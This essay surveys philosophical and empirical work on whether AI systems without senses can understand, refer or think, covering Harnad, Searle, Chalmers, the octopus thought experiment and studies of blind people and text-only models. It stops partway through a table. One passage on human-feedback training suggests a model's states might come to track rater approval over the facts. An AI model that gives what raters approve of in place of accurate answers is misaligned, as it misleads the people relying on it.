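# How missing or non-human senses could shape an AI system's understanding, behaviour and values

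## What sensory grounding is, and which AI systems lack it

Sensory grounding is a link, made through sensors, between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. A sensor is any device or organ whose state changes with its surroundings and which passes that change on to the system, such as an eye, a microphone or the thermometer in a thermostat. Most people who use the word "horse" have seen a horse, and their senses link the word to the animal. A program that has received only text has no such link of its own. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over what that program lacks. The argument matters much more now because of language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants.

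### The dictionary problem

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can come to mean anything in the world if only other symbols define them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) illustrated it by asking readers to imagine learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, never to the things the characters are about. Harnad thought the task would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, but they rely on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought the task would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and that a program that works on symbols alone is in the same position. He added in a footnote that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help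 this learner, a claim that is relevant to current models, which developers train on trillions of words.

Harnad drew on a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room, using rules written in English to match Chinese characters to other Chinese characters so well that people outside took his answers for a native speaker's. He would still understand no Chinese, and he concluded that a computer following the same rules would understand none either.

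*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle aimed his example at every kind of program, including neural networks, while Harnad aimed his only at the older style of AI that applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. Harnad also thought the problem could be solved. In his proposal, a learner keeps analog copies of the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. Experience filters these copies down to the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and the name "horse" attaches to those features. Words built out of grounded words inherit their grounding, so once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, a learner can understand "zebra" as "horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra on first meeting one.

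Very few words need to be learned through direct contact with the world if definitions can convey the rest. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) found that about 10% of a dictionary's words can define the remaining 90%, and that the smallest sufficient sets hold only about 1% of the dictionary. There are a great many such sets, so no particular list of words is indispensable. It is generous to assume that a definition is enough to convey a word. Still, the figures show that people don't need direct experience of everything they have words for, though on Harnad's account they need some.

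Whether this applies to language models is less obvious than either side tends to assume. In 1990 Harnad denied that neural networks were symbol systems, and he listed freedom from the grounding problem among their strengths. But the networks he had in mind learned from sensory input, and a text-only model (one trained only on text, with no images, sound or sensor readings) gets none. Such a model encodes "horse" as a pattern of numbers, called a representation. Similar inputs usually get similar patterns, and those for "horse" and "mule" end up close together because people write about the two animals in similar ways.

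In *Language writ large* (2025), an article in the form of a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad argues that ChatGPT lacks grounding completely and that more text cannot supply any. He accepts that people ground most of their words indirectly, through descriptions, but argues that descriptions work only for a learner who has already grounded some of the words in them by sensing and acting. In his view, ChatGPT has grounded no words this way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) surveys the dispute and cites several authors who disagree with him, because they hold that the relations among words carry much of their meaning or that a model can refer to things without having a body.

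Harnad's paper set movement aside to concentrate on the senses. Embodied cognition is a family of views on which thinking depends on having a body that perceives and acts, which is a broader requirement than his. *Grounding Intelligence*, by Abbate and Gaudenzi, starts from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's list of what human cognition rests on. The list includes the five outer senses, of which a camera supplies one, and inner senses such as the sense of where one's limbs are, the sense of the body's internal condition, feeling and reward. It also includes the body itself and its physical and social surroundings.

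### Five conditions

"No senses" can therefore describe quite different situations. Five of them come up again and again, often under the same name.

| Condition | What reaches the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No input at all | Nothing from outside, at any time | A mind that has never sensed anything |
| Text only | Words that people or programs wrote | A text-only language model |
| Recorded images and sound | Pictures and audio that someone else chose to take | An assistant to which a user sends a photograph |
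| Live sensors that the system can direct | Current readings, which change as the system moves or looks | A robot that can turn its camera |
| Internal signals | Readings of the system's own need or damage | An animal that is hungry or hurt |

No AI product in use fits the top row. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) calls a possible being that thinks but has never been able to sense a "pure thinker". He says language models are not pure thinkers, because they have inputs and outputs.

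Chalmers also mentions that defenders of language models could reply that text input is itself a sort of sense. A text box does come close to being a sensor by the definition above, because its state changes with its surroundings, but it only registers typing. If someone types "the horse is lame", the link runs from the horse through the typist's eyes and command of English before it reaches the model. For Harnad, this is what makes the model's words parasitic on other people's. A photograph of the horse reaches the model without anyone having to describe the horse in words.

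Seeing a photograph is very different from looking at a scene, because the photographer has already chosen the moment and the angle. A system that is unsure what is behind a horse in a photograph can't check. If it can direct a camera, it can move the camera and look. It can also learn which changes in the image its own movement caused, something it couldn't learn from any archive of pictures.

Internal signals are a separate dimension from live sensors, although the table may seem to rank them higher. A blind animal can still be hungry, and a machine with excellent cameras may need nothing. Chalmers counts bodily senses as senses, but it helps to separate them here because they carry information about the system's own state, which some researchers think is where preferences come from. These researchers use the term "internal embodiment" for lasting internal variables, such as need, fatigue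 or strain, that a system monitors and must regulate. A temperature sensor on a computer chip does not by itself give internal embodiment to the model running there, because the reading ordinarily goes to the cooling system and never enters the model's computation.

### Where current systems fall

Some text-only models still exist, including very large ones. NVIDIA's specification page *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* (2026) lists text as the only input type for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* puts DeepSeek V4's training data at more than 32 trillion tokens (the fragments into which a model divides its input). This is about as close as anyone has come to building Harnad's learner, which has a vast amount of text but no sensory access to the world. Text-only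 models are becoming rarer even at DeepSeek, which also offers an experimental version of its smaller V4 Flash that accepts images.

Most leading assistants are multimodal models, meaning their developers trained them on text together with images, sound or other sensor data. Anthropic's *Models overview* states that all current Claude models take images as well as text, and OpenAI's *Models* says the same of OpenAI's latest models. TecAdmin's roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports text and image input for Claude Fable 5.2, released that month. Support for sound varies. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists audio and video as unsupported, whereas Inkling, an openly downloadable model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, handles text, images and audio. Its makers also trained it on video, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling,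 a 975B parameter model*.

The claim that AI has no senses is no longer true without qualification. It fairly described most language models when critics such as Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote, in 2022, that such a model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words". Chalmers, who quotes them, sets out the critics' argument in two premises, that language models lack sensory capacities and that genuine thought requires such capacities. The first premise is now false for most leading models, at least if a supplied picture counts as sensory input. It is more accurate to say that today's assistants receive pictures that other people selected, seldom control a sensor, and have no signals of bodily need. An assistant that operates a computer is a partial exception, because it can request a new screenshot at any time and so has a live view that it directs, though only of a screen.

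Searle would have denied that accepting images amounts to grounding. He considered a robot with a television camera and replied that the man in the Chinese room would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from the camera. On this view, such additions supply what *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) calls "just more Chinese". Modern engineering can look like his picture, since most multimodal systems, as Xie and Alanwar note, convert images, sound and robot actions into tokens before a language model processes them. Harnad defends the case for robots. He answers that Searle can take over a program because a program is the same whoever carries it out, but seeing and moving are physical processes, so a man who takes over the robot's calculations has not become the robot. This reply seems to offer less support for an assistant that receives photographs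 as files, because each file is already a string of numbers when it arrives, and a person with enough time could do by hand everything the assistant does with it.

 

Image input can link a model to the world, but the model may not use it. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models conflicting pictures and text, and measured how far each model shifted weight towards the more reliable source. All the shifts went in the right direction, but they were between 11 and 82% as large as an ideal observer's, and many answers merely copied the text.

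Robots run by language models come closer to live sensing. Engineers take a model that handles text and images and train it further to turn a spoken or written instruction and a camera view into motor commands. Each movement can change what the camera shows next. Xie and Alanwar tested two such systems. One carried out the instructed task on 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. When the layout of the scene also identified the task, and the researchers swapped in an instruction for a different one, it carried out the instructed task on 0% of trials. The other system, π0.5, obeyed the swapped instruction on 28% of the same trials and completed neither task on 42%. In these trials the systems relied more on the scene than on the words, the reverse of the assistants' habit. Abbate and Gaudenzi would call most robots ungrounded despite their bodies, because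 their higher abilities do not grow out of simpler bodily ones. They make a partial exception for robots whose designers try to build cognition from the bottom up. Many robots do have a bodily sense of where their arms are, through joint sensors, but this sense does not detect needs or injuries.

An emulated brain is a computer simulation that reproduces a brain's activity neuron by neuron. It has no fixed place among the five conditions, because its builders could give it only text, or connect it to cameras, a simulated body or nothing. Emulating a human brain remains a thought experiment. Searle discussed a version that simulates the neuron firings of a native Chinese speaker, takes in written stories and gives written answers. It would receive only text, but its wiring would come from someone who grew up seeing and touching things. An emulation copied from an adult would differ from a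 text-only model even if both received the same words, because the emulation would have lost senses that the model never had.

### Three possible effects

A missing sense might limit what an AI system understands. It might also cause disorientation, meaning false or unstable beliefs about the time, the system's location or identity, or whether a situation is real. And it might alter the system's value profile, the overall pattern of what its choices show it prefers and how strongly. Writers on the subject often conflate these effects, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

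Even a model that answers every question about clocks and calendars correctly can't work out the current date from that knowledge alone. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, the date after which its training data stop. To know how many months have passed since then, the model needs a date in its input or a tool that fetches one. A person who wakes in a dark, unfamiliar room may not know where they are or what time it is, but they understand the world as well as they did the night before and want the same things.

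An AI system's values do not necessarily follow from how well it describes the world or whether it has a body. A model might describe hunger accurately but have no preference about whether anyone eats, or it might have learned roughly human preferences from human writing without ever having a body. Questions about hunger cannot distinguish these cases, because a system trained on enough human writing would answer them the same way in both. A researcher would have to give the system choices that require trade-offs, see what it gives up, and then test whether adding or removing a sensor changes those choices.

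## Whether a mind without senses could think about the world

Chalmers sets out the critics' argument in order to attack it. The argument is that language models lack senses, that genuine thought requires senses, and that language models therefore lack genuine thought. The first premise is out of date for most leading models, but the second would still rule out thought in a text-only model. The second premise, which Chalmers calls the sense-thought thesis, is that a being can think at a given time only if it was able to sense then or earlier. This allows for someone who loses every sense but goes on thinking with what the senses once supplied. He defines sensing broadly, so that any one of outside input, sensory experience or image-like representation is enough. The thesis is harder to refute as a result, because its condition is easier to meet.

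Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether thought depends on the senses. Aquinas wrote that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, and Hume traced every simple idea back to an impression. Plato and Descartes held that the intellect can work without the senses. But Aquinas and Aristotle applied the rule only to human beings, since they thought that God and the angels think without sensing. The rule would count against an AI system only if it covered every possible thinker, which neither of them claimed.

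### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make the most detailed case for the premise. They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, mainly the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker is trying to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that e can convey, and they define understanding as recovering i from e. Training text contains many examples of e but none of i, so the learner cannot work out how they pair up, however much text it is given.

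In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, and they illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it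 cannot connect the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

Bender and Koller add two plainer tests. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on a public site, with no examples of programs running, and must then give a program's output. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are unfair because the training data leave out what the tests require, and say that this is their point. They also cite one study in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and another in which toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

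Two other pairs of critics are often cited alongside Bender and Koller, but they make weaker claims. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) compares language models with people. It finds that the models of the time predicted fairly well which words people judge similar, but depended too much on patterns in text and too little on the desires, goals and beliefs that people use words to express. Lake and Murphy conclude that word meaning must be grounded in perception and action. This suggests that a text-only model's meanings differ from a person's, but a being with different meanings could still think. In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argue that language itself is too limited for a system trained on words alone to reach a human level of understanding. But they call such a system's common sense "skin deep", which implies that it has some. Of the three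 pairs, only Bender and Koller argue that such systems lack meaning entirely, and concluding that the systems also lack thought requires the further assumption that there is no thought without meaning.

Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment has proved a poor forecast of what language models can do. When they put A's question about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants answer such questions sensibly. They have been trained on far more text than the two people's messages available to the octopus, including much about bears. Bender and Koller denied that the amount of text matters, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise endless replies. Evidently a network can generalise to new questions instead. Their claim that good answers would still not amount to understanding survives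 this, but it then rests on their definition of meaning rather than on the octopus's mistakes. They also exempt systems trained on more than raw text, such as passages with labels for how one statement bears on another, so the argument in its original form covers only the text-prediction stage of an assistant's training.

In the slides for his lecture *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), Chalmers agrees that text does not fix meaning, because the same strings could in principle have meant something else, but he argues that text can still be good evidence of meaning. Suppose a model receives a huge number of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall. The simplest way to predict the answers is to assume that there are places joined by lines in a certain order, and that the station names stand for those places. Chalmers also points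 out that models can translate between human languages after studying unpaired text in each. Bender and Koller had foreseen this case, and wrote that accurate translation of this sort would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless translating well does not require understanding.

Something close to their photograph test has now been tried, with a result they would not have predicted. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reports that Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model to a language model without any pairs of pictures and words, using only which items each model treats as similar. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the method labelled 51.1% correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Ramidi and Scharp explain such matches by a causal chain. Mountains, trails and tents occur together in people's experience, so the words for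 them occur together in writing and the things themselves occur together in photographs.

They then return to the octopus. Given a camera, it could work out which things resemble each other in its pictures, search for the mapping that best fits this pattern to the pattern among the islanders' words, and so learn what "coconut" refers to without ever having seen one. This is a good reply to the claim that form carries no usable information about the world, but it relies on giving the octopus a sensor. Even if text narrows down what the words could be about, the octopus in their story still needs some contact with the world to find out which things fit the pattern. Ramidi and Scharp also caution that similar training methods might produce some of the agreement, and that people made all of the data, including by using cameras that record the light human eyes can see.

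### The floating man and the pure thinker

Chalmers's main reply to the premise, which does not depend on text, starts from an eleventh-century thought experiment by the Persian philosopher Avicenna. Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that none touches another. Avicenna was sure that this man would affirm that he exists, but not that he has limbs or that anything else exists. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Later writers drew a more modest conclusion, that a mind can be aware of itself without any sensory knowledge.

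The floating man has working eyes behind the covering, and he may be able to picture things or feel how his body is positioned. So the story suggests at most that thinking does not require using the senses. Chalmers needs a pure thinker that has never had senses and cannot form mental images. He knows of no human example. Helen Keller, who is sometimes mentioned as one, kept touch, smell and taste, and was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop the ability to think. His candidate is therefore an artificial system with no inputs that begins with arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

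Nothing in that description is contradictory, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is reason to think otherwise. The strongest such reason would be a discovery that all thinking has a hidden nature that involves sensing, as water turned out to be H2O. He considers five theories that might show this, each with a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all thoughts. Only a strong version would support the sense-thought thesis, but he finds only the weak versions plausible.

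| Theory | Weak version | Strong version | Chalmers's objection to the strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation makes up part of some concepts, such as "red" | It makes up part of every concept, even "two" | Research on people favours a non-sensory format for mathematics, and would not settle the matter for machines anyway |
| Externalism | Some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, depend on relations to the surroundings | All thoughts do | A thinker that borrows its concepts from nobody could still think that two plus two is four |
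| Extended mind | Active links to tools in the environment form part of some thinking | They form part of all thinking | The usual argument compares outside processes with inside ones, so it assumes that some thinking happens inside |
| Embodied mind | Bodily processes form part of some thinking | They form part of all thinking | Recent reviews of the evidence find the weak version much more plausible |
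| Enactive mind | Bodily movement forms part of some thinking | It forms part of all thinking | Arithmetic may require mental action, but hardly the ability to move |

Even Barsalou, whom Chalmers counts as a strong concept empiricist about people, allows that an AI system might have concepts without a sensory basis. The table is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that nothing could think without a body because human thought makes heavy use of one. Much of the evidence for embodied cognition is about people and supports only the claim about human thought.

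Chalmers himself calls these arguments quick and far from conclusive, and the step most open to attack comes before any of the five theories. Imagining a machine that prints proofs about prime numbers is easy, but it may not amount to imagining one that judges the proofs to be correct. A follower of Searle would say that one has imagined a calculator. Chalmers replies that if the word "thinking" turns out to apply only to what people do, then the machine is doing something else, which he calls "schminking", and this would matter just as much. His reply answers a critic who objects only to the use of the word "thinking", but not one who doubts that anything like thought is going on in the machine.

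Bender and Koller argue about what a system can learn from text. The pure thinker shows at best that a mind without senses could exist, which leaves another gap, because training on text might still be unable to produce one. Chalmers's slides include an argument meant to close this gap. An algorithm that truly minimised its errors in predicting text would plausibly need deep models of the world, and genuine thought along with them, so enough optimisation should eventually produce a thinker. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument could fail if no neural network can think, if an unthinking algorithm can predict just as well, or if optimisation cannot find the best algorithms. Bender and Koller would presumably raise the second objection, and nothing in the argument rules it out.

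### What a pure thinker could think

If a mind without senses is possible, its thinking would be narrow in some ways and surprisingly broad in others. Chalmers sees no obstacle to its doing arithmetic or thinking "I think, therefore I am". The concepts of self, thinking and judging seem to require no sense organ, and neither do "and", "exists", "object", "property", "cause", "law", "chance" or "truth". Such a mind could use these concepts to think about what lies outside it, supposing that another thinker exists, that something is causing its thoughts, or that there are quantities related by certain laws. If it could also observe its own thinking, it might have grounds for some of these guesses, and might even build a small science of its own thought patterns.

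A mind without senses, or "pure thinker", could not fully possess the concepts "red", "painful" or "loud". Without a body, it would also lack a full grasp of walking, dancing and singing, and would not know how to ride a bicycle. It could not think "that thing there", because that requires perceiving the thing, though it could perhaps single out one of its own thoughts as "this thought". Nor could it think about water or Barack Obama in the ordinary way, since that arguably requires some causal connection to them. In Obama's case, it could at most suppose that there is a person who fits a certain description.

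It is less clear whether a mind without senses could have the concepts of space and time. Chalmers is inclined to think that part of the ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it, so such a mind would have only the mathematical concept. Time may be easier to grasp, because a being that observes its own thoughts could notice that one comes after another.

Chalmers calls a pure thinker, meaning a mind without senses, a structuralist thinker. A structural description gives the relations among things but not what they are like. A person with red-green colour blindness can know that red lies near orange and opposite green, that it has long wavelengths and that people use it for warnings, without having the visual concept of red. A pure thinker would know nearly everything outside its own mind in this way. In Chalmers's account, human concepts have one layer that comes from acquaintance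 with experience and another that comes from the roles concepts play in reasoning. A pure thinker has the reasoning layer but almost none of the experiential one.

This loss is larger than the long list of available concepts suggests. A diagram of stations and lines fits every network with the same layout, so a being that knows only the diagram cannot tell which network it is thinking about. Knowing that the links are causal or lawful rules out some networks, but does not single out one. The philosopher Catherine Wilson, writing about Descartes's immortal souls, thought that minds without bodies would be "numb and inert" and "almost nothing". Chalmers agrees that being such a mind would not be much fun, but denies that a mind capable of mathematics and physics is almost nothing.

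### What language restores, and Mary's limit

A text-only model has more to work with than a pure thinker, which has no senses at all, because the model receives words. Chalmers compares it most closely to a "pure thinker/talker", which can think and can understand and produce language but has no other senses. He doesn't claim that any language model is one. He asks what such a being could do in order to learn how much the missing senses would limit a model that could think.

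Lacking senses would limit a thinker/talker, which can converse, much less than a pure thinker, which can only think. A thinker/talker can learn history and science by being told. After enough sentences about Obama, it can think about him, just as newspaper readers who have never met him can. It can even think about someone as "that person". If a speaker says "that person is hungry", it can answer "that person should eat" and mean the same individual, though it relies on the speaker's sight to pick the individual out.

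Chalmers compares the thinker/talker's grasp of red to that of Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. Jackson argued that she learns something new when she leaves and sees red for the first time. Inside the room she can use the word "red" correctly and say a great deal about it, but her grasp of it depends on other people's use of the word and on her theoretical knowledge. Chalmers thinks the thinker/talker's grasp of pain and bodily movement, and arguably of space, is limited in the same way.

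The Mary example also shows that this limit need not have much effect on what a system can say. Chalmers suggests that if Mary reasoned perfectly, leaving the room might not let her answer any question about colour that she could not answer before. This fits his view that sensing adds little to performance on written tasks, and it means that a written test is a poor way to detect what is missing. In slides for a debate two months later, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands, and suggests that current models may do the first without the second. Beyond that, he says, whether they really understand becomes at some point a question about words.

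Mary's case does not transfer straightforwardly to machines. When she leaves the room, light reaches parts of her visual system that reading about colour never engaged. A language model receives images, like text, as numbers, and processes both in much the same way. Chalmers finds this puzzling. Perhaps neither text-only models nor models that take images have sensory concepts, or perhaps only those that take images do. He leans tentatively towards a third possibility, that a text-only model also has them when it processes an image written out as text. If so, the difference between being inside Mary's room and outside it is much less sharp for a language model than for Mary.

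### Reference through other people

Whether a model's words are about anything is a separate question from whether it thinks. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" produced in two ways. Ants at a picnic happen to trace it in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke's message says something false about Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's message is about Peano even though the only sentence he has read about Peano was wrong, so that everything he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel better.

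They argue that Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this externalist account of reference. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about "water", yet each group was talking about its own liquid. He also observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet they mean elms by "elm" because they defer to those who can.

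If referring to a thing requires neither beliefs nor experience nor the ability to recognise it, then the lack of sensory contact is no special obstacle for a language model. Its training text consists of strings that people used to refer to things, and the strings have this history whether or not the model can trace it. Mandelkern and Linzen claim that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, as Luke does and the ants do not, but they do not claim to have proved that the words refer. They leave aside whether the model itself refers to Peano, as a speaker does.

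The weak point is whether a language model belongs to a speech community. Kripke thought that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for whatever the community uses it for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this condition to argue against Mandelkern and Linzen: a speaker who knows nothing about Peano can still borrow his name, but only if they intend to defer to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They reply that the intention can be minimal, since small children refer to things without any idea of a speech community, and that nobody should hold models to a higher standard than children. But they leave open whether a model has even this minimal intention.

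Mandelkern and Linzen close with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it, and writes messages about Peano and requests to be let out. Most people would say that he refers to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen infer that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. The example supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy has a human brain and wants to get out, which may be why readers credit him with intentions.

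In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding: sensorimotor, communicative, epistemic, relational and referential. They treat referential grounding, the capacity to pick out particular things in the world, as central. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), who reject their conclusion, write in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that Coelho Mollo and Millière see two ways for a model to get referential grounding without a body. The first is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings. This may give some of the model's internal states the function of tracking the world. The second is text prediction alone, in limited domains where researchers find internal states that do track the world. A difficulty with the first route is that raters reward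 answers they approve of, so the states might have the function of tracking approval, which won't match the facts when raters are mistaken.

Floridi and colleagues argue that any such tracking is second-hand. They diagram two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the first, the person consults and interprets texts, and can also go and look. On the second, a model processes the question and produces a string, which a person interprets. The diagram has an arrow from the person to the world but none from the model. They conclude that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, by using text from people who had already connected the words to things. They call this "epistemic parasitism". On their account, the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", but not that it is.

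The mathematics accompanying the diagrams serves mainly to define error. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader draws from the model's output. The model is sound on h if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), and any claim outside the human set counts as a hallucination. A true statement can therefore be a hallucination, as when an airline's or a shop's chatbot correctly answers a question that its own documents do not cover. The definition is useful for judging reliability, but it does not establish anything about grounding. Floridi and colleagues leave the arrow to the world out of the model's route when they set up the framework, and they say that this arrow plays a mainly conceptual role. The mathematics therefore does not support their conclusion that models lack access to the world,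 which depends on their philosophical arguments.

Those arguments are less opposed to Mandelkern and Linzen than they sound. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model's words may stand in referential relations "derivatively", through the people who wrote the text. They also accept that a person can be connected to Paris by reliable documents, or by belonging to a community that includes people who have been there. Luke's link to Peano is derivative in the same way. To treat Luke differently from the model, they have to appeal to something else about him. They say that he has other concepts that rest on his own perception and action, and that he can be asked to justify what he says and held responsible for it. The first reason is close to Harnad's position. The second has little to do with senses, since a sighted robot might lack this accountability and Izzy might have it.

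Floridi and colleagues extend the verdict to robots and to models that take images because, they argue, a camera file or sensor reading is just another representation, which the system processes without experiencing the world. This is the weakest part of their case. The signals that travel from the retina to the brain are also representations of a sort, yet we don't conclude that people are cut off from what they see. Floridi and colleagues would answer that people have experience and machines do not. If that is the difference, whether a machine's words are grounded would depend on whether it is conscious, and a better camera or a more agile body could never ground them.

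## What a system learns about the sensory world from text, and what images add

Researchers can measure how much a text-only model has learned about colours, shapes and textures, whether or not its words refer to anything. People born blind are a useful comparison. They have other senses, but they can't learn by touch or hearing that a banana is yellow, so what they know about colour almost certainly comes from other people's words.

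### What people born blind know about appearance

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted people what colour various things are, and how likely two things of the same kind are to match. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But like the sighted participants, they thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably share a colour and that two cars might well not, and they gave similar reasons. Barratt notes in a summary for the British Psychological Society that they also made these inferences about invented objects. These results are nearly the opposite of what many people assume, which is that someone born blind could memorise the fact that marigolds are yellow but would never really understand colour. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at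 Johns Hopkins University whose group ran the study, traces that assumption back to John Locke in comments published by the National Eye Institute (2021).

Results for animals were more mixed. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults born blind with two sighted groups of 20 and 35 people. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour, though the blind participants missed some finer distinctions. For example, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be bigger than cows.

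The disagreement over colour is surprising, because sighted people find an animal's colour easier to put into words than its shape or texture. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and wings, but that knowledge doesn't help much in working out whether it is brown or grey. A language model might likewise infer what things look like from text that never describes their appearance.

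People can also know a fact about appearance without using it. *Haptic Compensation* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the foods into groups.

Sighted people's judgments are not the only sensible standard, however. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds or mammals are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar a swamp and a bay are. But it notes that experts and people who live close to nature rely less on an animal's looks than sighted people in industrialised societies usually do. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect what people pay attention to rather than anything blind people are missing.

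Blind people are an imperfect comparison for language models. A blind person has a body and can stroke a cat, but a model gets far more language. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude less than the training text of a large language model.

### Colour and direction in text-only models

The first evidence that text gives models something similar came from colour words. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues measured the distances between text-only models' representations of colour words and compared them with the distances between colour chips in CIELAB, a colour space in which colours that look more different to people lie further apart. The two sets of distances matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool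 ones. This suggests that the way people write about colours carries some of the structure of how those colours look.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples that tied words to positions in a small grid drawn with text characters, or to numerical codes for colours. They then tested the models on related words that the examples had not covered. A model shown what "left" meant in the grid, for instance, might have to apply "right". Smaller models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3, then among the most capable language models, managed several of the untaught words. This suggests that a model can learn from text how a group of words relate to one another, and then needs only a few examples to connect the whole group to something outside language.

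Later text-only models have gone much further than either of these results. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B, a text-only model from Meta, before any training as an assistant. They gave it definitions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded the representation it formed just before producing the word. These representations predicted how people rate things within a category, such as how fast or how large different animals are. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.817. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The same representations helped predict the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects, even in areas that handle the earliest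 stages of vision. The brain result is limited evidence, because the researchers first had to fit a statistical model to each person's scans.

People looked at sets of three pictures and chose the odd one out. The model's representations predicted 52.4% of their choices, compared with a third for guessing and an upper limit of 67.7% set by how much people agree with one another. The predictions were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Ningyu Xu and colleagues note a parallel with blind people, and suggest that such information may be hard to learn from language or missing from it altogether.

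### Measuring how closely a model's concepts match people's

A simple way to compare a model with people is to have both rate the same words, then correlate their ratings one sense at a time. This can miss how the senses combine, as the invented ratings below show on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Word | People: smell | People: sight | People: taste | Model: smell | Model: sight | Model: taste |
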